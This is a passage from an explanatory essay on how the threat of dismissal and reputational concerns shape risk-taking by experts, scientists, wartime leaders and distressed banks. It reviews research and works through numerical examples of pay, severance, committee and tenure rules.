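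High status protects a firm only against some kinds of doubt. Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman, in *Betrayal as Market Barrier*, studied corporate law firms in Boston, which often added family law but avoided representing plaintiffs in personal injury cases. Their corporate clients strongly disapproved of that work because they saw a lawyer who sues companies for injured individuals as having changed sides. Such clients may leave a firm because they doubt its loyalty, even if they are sure of its ability. The reputation models in the earlier sections do not cover this because observers in them care only about an expert's ability.

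### Outsiders in open contests

An outsider to a field may have an excellent record somewhere else. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) examined 166 problems that the laboratories of large companies had opened to anyone, and more than 12,000 scientists took part. Scientists were more likely to win the further a problem lay from their own field. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani regard as outsiders to the scientific establishment, also did better than men.

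The contest results don't show that outsiders take more risks, because nobody had a reason to be careful. The judges did not know who had written each entry, and nobody's job depended on the result, so people whose entries failed lost some time but no reputation. Apart from the effort of entering, V(failure) was the same as V(now), so the break-even probability was 0 for both insiders and outsiders.

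Different knowledge is a better explanation than risk-taking. In *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, an earlier working paper on such contests, Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2006) found that winners often worked at the edge of their expertise or beyond it, and mostly relied on existing solutions. A chemist who recognises a drug company's problem as one that paint makers solved long ago takes little risk by entering. The company may think the entry is unlikely to succeed, but the chemist has seen the method work.

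Outsiders can win more often than insiders even if their entries are worse on average. Suppose an entry needs a score of 75 to win, and scores are normally distributed. Insiders' entries average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, while outsiders' average 45 with a standard deviation of 15. About 0.6% of insiders' entries will reach 75, compared with 2.3% of outsiders', so outsiders win nearly four times as often. The lower average doesn't hurt the company, which pays for the winner and ignores the rest, but a patient or an investor bears the bad results as well as the good ones.

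Outside contests, moving away from one's field usually goes badly. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found across millions of papers and patents that the impact of new work fell steeply as researchers moved further from their earlier work. The contest findings probably concern a different kind of move. A contest entrant brings a familiar method to a problem that someone else has defined, and enters only if the method seems to fit. A scientist who changes fields also has to find a good question and persuade readers who have never heard of her.

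### Scientists before and after tenure

Scientists can be cautious even when nobody doubts their ability. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) start from the fact that a scientist's career depends on publications, because distant colleagues can't see how hard she worked or how risky her project was. Suppose that diligent scientists fail to publish 20% of safe projects and 50% of risky ones, and lazy scientists fail to publish 60% of safe ones. If these three kinds of project are equally common, 46% of failures will come from laziness. A community that wants people to work therefore has to reward publication, so scientists lose out when their risky projects fail.

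In the main numerical example, a scientist chooses how likely a project is to fail completely. The average value of a successful project equals its chance of failure, so a project with a 50% chance of failure is worth 0.5 on average if it succeeds. Research is most productive at 50%, where each diligent scientist contributes 0.25 on average. Scientists dislike uncertain pay because their satisfaction rises with the square root of pay, and full effort lowers their satisfaction by 0.1.

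If every publication earned a scientist the same reward, the scientist would choose projects that could not fail, and in this example those projects are worthless.

| Pay | Chance of failure the scientist accepts | Average value of research | Scientist's own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of what she publishes | 33% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| The square of that value | 50% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A fixed 0.25, if others can check her effort and risk | 50% | 0.25 | 0.40 |

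If a paper's reward is the square of its value, one great paper earns as much as many decent ones, so scientists take the right amount of risk but strongly dislike the scheme. Gross and Bergstrom argue that because scientists set their own customs for awarding jobs and prestige, they won't adopt this scheme. The custom that suits them best spreads rewards more evenly and yields an average value of about 0.20, roughly a fifth below the maximum.

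All scientists in this model have the same ability and none is about to lose a job, so its explanation for caution is separate from the one in Holmstrom's model. Each scientist also attempts only one project. In practice, scientists can run a safe project alongside a risky one and can often publish something from a failed project, so the effect is probably smaller.

Tenure resembles the fixed wage in the table, except that nobody checks the effort. An untenured professor has a thin record and a known decision date, and she can survive safely by publishing a steady run of respectable papers. She should therefore be cautious before the decision and bolder afterwards, and American professors do produce more novel, high-risk work once they have tenure. The change comes at the tenure year, so professors of the same career age who got tenure in different years change course at different times.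 A comparison with scientists in research settings without tenure also supports a link to tenure.

Despite the extra risk, professors write fewer highly cited papers after tenure. In mathematics and sociology they also publish much less, though output usually stays high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry. One possible reason, described by Gross and Bergstrom, is that the guarantee that makes risk bearable also removes a reason to work hard. Novel work may also take professors further from what they know, where Hill and colleagues would expect it to have less impact. Luck may explain part of the fall, because universities give tenure to people who have just done unusually well, but it can't explain why the work becomes more novel.

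Comparisons of professors' work before and after tenure are good evidence that the threat of dismissal makes people with thin records careful. They don't test for gambling for resurrection, which would appear among candidates who expected to be denied tenure, because most of those candidates left and so aren't in the comparisons.

### Leaders who are losing a war

A leader who is losing a war has a bad record and very high status. In Downs and Rocke's argument, citizens don't know what the leader knew when he went to war, so they can't tell a reasonable risk that failed from a reckless one. They judge him by the result and remove him if he loses. That threat discourages careless wars, but it also tempts him to fight on once a war is going badly. Citizens could promise to forgive a leader who settles early, but then he would have less reason to avoid the war.

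The political scientist Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), worked out which leaders have reason to gamble for resurrection in war. A dictator with a strong police force can survive a modest defeat, and an elected leader will lose office but can retire safely. Goemans was most interested in regimes between the two, which exclude much of the population from power but can't fully repress it. Their leaders risk prison, exile or death after even a small defeat.

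Suppose each leader values victory at 1, keeping office after a modest defeat at 0.8, losing office unharmed at 0, and prison, exile or death at −2. A leader can accept a modest defeat now or fight on, which will end in victory or in a disaster that brings severe punishment for any leader.

| Leader | Value of settling now | Value of disaster | Chance of victory needed to fight on |
|---|---|---|---|
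| Dictator with firm control | 0.8 | −2 | 93% |
| Elected leader | 0 | −2 | 67% |
| Leader of a half-repressive regime | −2 | −2 | 0 |

All three face the same punishment for disaster, but only the third would also face it for settling, so he will keep fighting if he has any chance of victory. Like the expert below the dismissal line, he gambles because he has no safe option.

Goemans found that wars lasted longer when the losing side had a half-repressive regime. He also used government archives to study the First World War. Germany's leaders feared upheaval at home if they had nothing to show for the sacrifices, and demanded more as their prospects got worse. In February 1917 they resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, accepting that it would probably bring the United States into the war, which it did two months later.

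Regime type is a better measure than the leader's fate after the war, because it exists before the war begins, whereas a leader may be punished for dragging out a hopeless war. But half-repressive regimes also differ from others in ways that could prolong a war. For instance, their enemies may not trust them to keep a peace agreement. There are also few large wars to compare.

Ordinary insecurity seems to have the opposite effect. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders with a higher risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. A leader who may lose an election still has something to protect, like the fund managers who cut their risk when jobs were scarce.

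### Banks just above the line

Banks are the original case of gambling for resurrection, and their equivalent of dismissal is closure by regulators. After the savings and loan crisis, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires regulators to restrict banks whose capital, the owners' stake as a share of assets, is too low. Regulators generally have to close a bank soon after its capital falls to 2%.

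Ben-David and colleagues examined the quarterly reports filed by every American commercial bank, covering 15,915 banks in 1985–1994 and 8,131 in 2005–2014. Each period includes a banking crisis, and the 1991 law applied throughout the second. They called a bank distressed if it was in the bottom tenth for both its capital ratio and its capital relative to the usual swings in its earnings, which indicates how bad a run of losses it could survive. Distressed banks were about ten times as likely as the average bank to fail within three years.

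A bank that wants to gamble would offer depositors higher interest, use their money for risky loans and keep paying its owners dividends. Distressed banks did the reverse. In the first period, over the year after they became distressed and compared with other banks at the same time, they

- cut their total assets by 8.2% and their loans by 8.7%
- cut their staff by 7% and their dividends by 26%
- paid depositors slightly less, and held 9.2% less in deposits.

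The results for the second period were similar. In both periods, distressed banks raised their capital ratios by about 0.8 percentage points, but during the 2009–2011 crisis those that received no government money raised theirs by only about 0.3 points. Distressed banks' earnings also became steadier. These banks were losing about 7% of their capital every quarter, so their ratios would have fallen if they had done nothing.

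These banks had bad records, but most could still survive by playing safe. About 80% were still open three years later. In the earlier example, an expert at 0.50 took too much risk only if she had more than a 44% chance of losing her job when playing safe, while these banks' chance of failure was around 20%. Many also had a parent company, which was their main source of new capital.

In *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020), a revised version of the study, the average distressed bank had a capital ratio of 4.3% in the first period and 5.7% in the second, both well above 2%. The typical distressed bank is like the expert just above the dismissal line, who becomes extremely careful, so the average is weak evidence about banks below the line.

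The earlier banking example shows why a bank just above the line might refuse a gamble. The gamble had a 20% chance of adding 30 to the assets and an 80% chance of losing 20. Suppose a bank owes depositors 100 and has assets of 104.5, a capital ratio of 4.3%. If its owners counted only the money, they would gamble, because gambling leaves them 6.9 on average and playing safe leaves them 4.5. But they would also lose the bank's loyal customers and licence if it closed. If these are worth 5, playing safe is worth 9.5 and gambling only 7.9. The insolvent bank with assets of 95, which regulators are about to close, would still gamble.

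In theory, gambling is more likely at the banks that later failed, which the 2020 version examines separately. They also cut their assets, deposits and staff and stopped paying dividends, but most couldn't raise new capital, and losses used up the capital they had. In the first period, these banks also paid higher deposit rates than distressed banks that survived. This is a small sign of gambling, although a bank that depositors distrust may have to pay more just to keep them.

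After the 1991 law, distressed banks raised their capital ratios by over 50% more than they had before it. This fits the idea that a clear threshold makes those above it more careful, but the larger effect did not last into the second period. The results in both versions also cover only risks that appear in banks' reports. Ben-David and colleagues checked one possible source of hidden risk, loans to a bank's own executives, and found that distressed banks made fewer of them.

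### Banks that seem to have gambled

Ben-David and colleagues cite other work with different results. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen (2012) found that publicly traded American banks tended to move into riskier assets after their share price slumped. A share price reflects losses that a bank hasn't yet reported, so banks with slumping share prices may be in deeper trouble than banks with low capital ratios. Baldursson and Portes (2013) found that after markets seized up in August 2007, Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own owners and other big borrowers. Iceland's three large banks all collapsed the following year.

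Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap (2017) studied Italian banks whose profits had dropped sharply. About a third of them recovered, and those that did had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. This suggests that, at least in this sample, troubled banks could recover by taking less risk, and that gambling may have hurt their chances.

When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds and fixed-rate loans that American banks already held lost about $2.2 trillion in value. A bank can insure against such losses with interest-rate swaps, contracts that pay out when rates rise. In *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks*, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) used reports covering almost 95% of bank assets and found that more than three-quarters of banks made no material use of swaps. The banks that depended most on uninsured depositors, who have good reason to withdraw their money,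 sold or reduced the protection they had. According to a Hoover Institution summary, this let them book profits at once but left them exposed if rates rose further, which is "reminiscent of classic gambling for resurrection".

Silicon Valley Bank had hedged about 12% of its securities against rising interest rates at the end of 2021, but only 0.4% a year later. It may have seemed to have a safe way out until March 2023, when it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and would raise new capital. Its depositors fled the next day, and the bank failed. Banks whose depositors can withdraw their money in a day may have no safe way to admit a loss, even if their capital ratio looks healthy.

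The motive is still uncertain, because managers who only wanted better profits for the year would also have sold the swaps. Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024) absorbed the earlier study into *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, dropping gambling from the title. They found that banks used derivatives to protect only 6% of their assets, and instead shielded the value shown in their accounts. They did this by moving more bonds into a category that lets a bank record a bond at roughly what it paid if it promises to hold the bond until it matures. Regulators mostly measured capital from those accounts, so a bank could stay above its dismissal line on paper even when a further rise in rates would ruin it. This makes the measured line less useful than it looks, both for regulators and for researchers studying who gambles below it.

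## Pay and review rules that change the incentive

An employer who wants better advice has to deal with both an expert at 0.90, who turns down risks that her client would like her to take, and an expert at 0.35, who is about to lose her job and takes any risk at all. Rules that make the first expert bolder can leave the second's behavior unchanged or make it worse.

### A bonus for success

In the running example, where the client's threshold is 0.5 and the dismissal line is at 0.40, an expert with a reputation of 0.90 loses 0.15 after a failure and gains about 0.05 after a success, so her break-even probability is 0.76. Suppose the employer adds a bonus worth 0.10 to her, on the same scale as reputation, whenever a risky recommendation succeeds. She then gains about 0.15 from a success, as much as she loses from a failure, and her break-even probability falls to about 0.5. If her cases'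 chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the bonus raises the share in which she recommends the risk from 24% to about half.

To set the bonus, the employer has to know how much the expert cares about her reputation. Lukyanov and Vlasova point out that this doesn't affect the break-even probability without a bonus, but does with one, because the bonus is a fixed amount. An expert who valued her reputation twice as highly would still have a break-even probability of 61% with a bonus of 0.10.

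The right bonus also varies by expert. An expert at 0.99 loses so little by failing that a bonus of 0.10 would make her accept a 16% chance of success. An expert at 0.50 would lose her job if she failed, so the same bonus lowers her break-even probability only from 0.90 to 0.85. She would need a bonus of 1.33, nearly as much as the job is worth.

At 0.35 the bonus doesn't help, because the expert already accepts any odds. At 0.20, where one success can't save her job, it does harm, because a lucky success now pays 0.10 and she loses nothing by failing. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove more generally that a bonus can only increase risk-taking unless the employer can also fine experts for failure. Stopping the expert at 0.35 from accepting less than even odds would take a fine of 1.52, the full value of keeping her job, and few people about to lose their income could pay it.

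### Severance, and who should get it

Suppose instead that the employer pays 0.76 in severance to everyone he dismisses. The expert at 0.50 now leaves with 0.76 after a failure instead of nothing, so her break-even probability falls from 0.90 to 0.82, which is (1.50 − 0.76)/(1.67 − 0.76). But the expert at 0.35 collects the severance whether she plays safe or takes the risk and fails, so V(now) and V(failure) rise by the same amount and her break-even probability stays at 0.

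To stop her, the employer has to give her something she can lose by gambling. Suppose she gets the 0.76 only if she makes no risky recommendation before the review. Playing safe is worth 0.76, a failure is worth 0, and a success is worth 1.52 because she keeps the job. She breaks even when the probability of success is 0.76/1.52, or 0.5.

| Reputation | No special pay | Bonus of 0.10 for success | 0.76 for everyone dismissed | 0.76 only for those who took no risk |
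|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | no preference | 0 | no preference | refuses every risk |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The conditional payment works fairly well for every expert whom one success could save from dismissal, with break-even probabilities between 0.49 and 0.54. It makes the expert at 0.20 too cautious, because she would give up 0.76 even if she backed something almost certain to succeed.

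Before paying the expert, the employer has to see whether she took a risk. He doesn't have to judge whether the odds were good, because she now has a reason to judge them properly herself. A hospital can check its operating list, but an investor will find this harder, because a fund always holds some risk and he sees only its return.

For that case, Van Wesep and Wang (2014) find in *The prevention of excess managerial risk taking* that severance can keep executives with poor results from taking bad risks to meet their targets, provided that complete failure cancels the payment. In the example, cancelling it after a failure works as well at 0.35 as cancelling it after any risk, because an expert who succeeds keeps her job and wouldn't collect severance anyway. An investor could treat a very large loss as the sign of a failed gamble, but he would still miss a strategy that earns small profits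 for years and crashes after he has paid.

For experts who are too cautious, paying after failures is cheaper than paying after successes. A payment of 0.10 after each failure would also bring the expert at 0.90 down to 0.5. At that cutoff, three-quarters of her risky recommendations succeed, so a success bonus costs 0.075 per recommendation on average and a failure payment 0.025. Lukyanov and colleagues find that the cheapest contract pays as much after failures as its cap allows and adds success pay only to supply the rest of the incentive. The same contract would be a mistake at 0.35, because an expert who got 0.10 for failing and nothing for playing safe would take the risk even in a hopeless case.

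Severance can also encourage a chief executive to reveal that the firm needs a new strategy, even if he might lose his job as a result. *Incentives for CEOs to Exit* (Inderst and Mueller, 2005) proposes combining it with a base wage and options, which pay only if the share price rises above a set level. Suppose he forfeits shares and options when he leaves. Under a good strategy, the price will be 120 with a probability of 80% and 80 otherwise, and under a bad one the probabilities are reversed. One share is worth 112 to him if the strategy is good and 88 if it is bad. Seven options to buy at 100 are also worth 112 if it is good, but only 28 if it is bad. He will therefore admit that the strategy is bad for severance of 28 if he holds the options, compared with 88 if he holds the share.

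*Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) helps explain why options can encourage gambling. In its model, an employee can freely add pure noise to his results. To deter him, his pay must make each extra unit of output worth no more to him than the one before. For an employee who is neutral about risk and can't pay fines, that means a fixed share of output. The hedge fund manager whose fund had fallen to 95 gained from an even bet because he earned 20% of everything above 100. With a flat 2% of the fund, he would earn 1.9 on average whether he gambled or not. Even if pay is a fixed share, a dismissal line can encourage gambling, because the unit of output that takes the expert across it is worth more to her than the one before.

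### A second approval

Employers can instead leave pay alone and require a committee to approve risky advice. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's baseline, a committee that approves a fixed share of proposals, whatever the evidence, doesn't change an expert's break-even probability, so the expert at 0.90 still proposes the same 24 cases in every hundred. About 22 go ahead if the committee approves 90%, and about 11 if it approves 45%. The 24 cases succeed 88% of the time on average, so nearly every rejection leaves the client worse off. For the expert at 0.35, rejections limit the damage from bad proposals, but the expert keeps making them.

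Gatekeeping also slows learning about ability. A high-ability surgeon who starts at 0.50 needs about eight outcomes, on average, to reach 0.90. If she proposes ten operations a year, that takes less than a year if 90% are approved and more than two and a half years if 30% are. Low-ability surgeons also go undetected for longer.

A committee that examines the evidence does better. If it approves only cases with at least a 50% chance of success, every case that goes ahead must meet both the expert's standard and the committee's. This prevents the gambles at 0.35 but doesn't reduce the caution at 0.90, and it works only if the committee can read the scan as well as the surgeon can.

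Lukyanov and colleagues also consider a one-sided review that vetoes the bad projects it detects. Its effect on caution depends on how observers treat a veto. If the review catches half of the projects that would fail, and a veto doesn't harm her reputation, the expert at 0.90 lowers her standard from 76% to 61%. If observers count a veto as a failure, her standard stays at 76%, though the client still avoids some losses.

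The effect of voting rules is harder to predict. Lukyanov and Vlasova argue that experts on a committee become more cautious when a risk needs more votes, because each vote is less likely to decide the outcome but observers still judge the expert by it. Suppose the other two doctors on a three-member board each vote for an operation in 30% of cases, independently of one another. A doctor's own vote decides 49% of cases if one vote is enough, and 9% if the board must be unanimous. If voting for the operation in itself lowers her reputation by 0.01, a doctor with a reputation of 0.50 and no risk of dismissal needs a 65% chance of success to vote for it under the first rule and 87% under the second. If the vote instead raises her reputation by 0.01, she needs only 55% and 33%. The argument therefore holds only if observers dislike boldness, but in Chen's model they admire it, because refusing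 a risk looks like an admission of weakness.

### Tolerating early failure

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asked how to pay someone to try methods that will probably fail at first. In his model, a worker chooses in each of two periods whether to shirk, use the usual method, or try a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, it looks better than the usual one. Her employer sees only whether she succeeds or fails.

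Suppose the usual method works 60% of the time. The new method has a 50% chance of working on the first try and, if it does, an 86% chance on the next. A worker who tries the new method and fails goes back to the usual one.

| Results in the two periods | Usual method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 36% | 43% |
| Success, failure | 24% | 7% |
| Failure, success | 24% | 30% |
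| Failure, failure | 16% | 20% |

Trying the new method brings slightly more successes on average than keeping to the old one, 1.23 against 1.20. But an early success followed by a failure is more than three times as likely from a worker who never tried the new method. Manso's best contract therefore pays nothing for a first success. It pays well for two successes in a row, and enough for a success after a failure to keep the worker making an effort. If the new method also takes a lot of extra effort, the employer may have to pay for a first failure too. That happens when, as here, a first failure is better evidence of experimenting (50% likely with the new method, 40% with the old) than two successes are (43% and 36%).

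Paying for failure attracts shirkers, who fail most often, so the employer has to raise the reward for two successes as well. He must also commit to pay terms for both periods at the start, because if he sets pay one period at a time he may be unable to get anyone to experiment. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also pushes workers towards the usual method. Where the push towards the usual method is the stronger effect, he should keep some workers after a failure even though dismissing them would be cheaper.

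In a laboratory experiment that Manso ran with Ederer, pay that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation. In a real job, however, people may not believe a promise to tolerate failure. Bank of America gave a team 25 branches to test new services and told it to expect 30% of its experiments to fail, but only 10% failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that with too many failures "we just won't be accepted".

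In Manso's model, a failure gives information about the method but not about the worker's ability. When it also gives information about ability, tolerating failure harms the employer more. Suppose the employer in the running example promises not to dismiss anyone at the next review. The expert at 0.50 then requires a 60% chance of success instead of 90%, and the expert at 0.35 requires 54% instead of accepting any chance. Job security improves both experts' advice, which none of the payments did. But the promise also means keeping every expert who fails at 0.50, and three-quarters of them are low-ability.

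### Dismissal for playing safe, and tenure

In *Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions*, Aghion and Jackson (2016) studied this trade-off when dismissal is the only incentive available. Neither the leader nor her employer knows whether she is competent, and she wants only to stay in office. Each period, she gets a private hint about whether a risky opportunity is good. If she plays safe, the employer learns nothing. If he dismisses leaders only after failures, she will always play safe.

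Suppose half of all leaders are competent. A competent leader's hints are right 90% of the time, and an incompetent leader's are right 50% of the time. A leader who acts on a good hint then succeeds 70% of the time. The employer can make her act by replacing some of the leaders who play safe. In the two-period version, he keeps those who succeed, replaces those who fail, and keeps 70% of those who play safe. A leader with a good hint then does equally well whether she acts or plays safe.

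Of 100 leaders, 50 get a good hint, and 15 of those fail and lose their jobs. The other 50 correctly play safe, but the employer replaces 15 of them too. Of the 30 leaders he dismisses, 10 are competent, and seven or eight of those had done nothing wrong. He also pays for two replacements for every leader who failed.

The threat of dismissal makes leaders less cautious, but too strong a threat would make them gamble. If he kept fewer than 30% of those who played safe, leaders with bad hints would take the risk too, since it would still succeed 30% of the time.

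If replacing leaders is expensive, the employer does better by granting tenure immediately. Suppose he gains 1 from a good opportunity, loses 1.2 from a bad one, and values both periods equally. An average leader is then worth 0.17 a period to him, and immediate tenure is better if replacing her costs more than about 0.07. A leader with tenure has no reason to distort her choices, but half of the leaders he keeps are incompetent.

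Over a longer horizon, the employer can combine the two with probation. Under the tenure rule that Aghion and Jackson analyse, a leader must take the risk an exact number of times by a set date and succeed in a certain share of those attempts. If the employer requires four successes in five attempts, 92% of competent leaders and 19% of incompetent ones pass. If he requires eight in ten, 93% and 5% pass, but probation roughly doubles to about 20 periods, because it takes twice as many attempts and good hints come only half the time. Aghion and Jackson prove that a sufficiently patient employer can get almost as much this way as he would from a leader who was competent from the start.

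The deadline itself causes some gambling. A leader who must make three more attempts with three periods left will take the risk every time, whatever her hints suggest. A later deadline makes this rare but slows learning even more. The rule also depends on the employer keeping his promise never to review her again, as universities do when they grant tenure.

Voters can't make that promise. If they judge a leader only by her current reputation, she can keep her reputation and her office by playing safe, because replacing her has a cost and the new leader is no more likely to be competent. Aghion and Jackson show that voters can then do worse than if they replaced every leader after one term. A one-term limit frees the leader to act, but voters lose the good leaders along with the bad. A two-term limit halves the number of replacements, and it works if replacement is so costly that voters would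 re-elect a leader even after a failure. If they would drop her, she plays safe in her first term, and a one-term limit is better. Dutta and Yanni (2017), in *On Inducing Agents with Term Limits to Take Appropriate Risk*, are more optimistic about two terms, finding that they considerably help an employer who can't commit himself.
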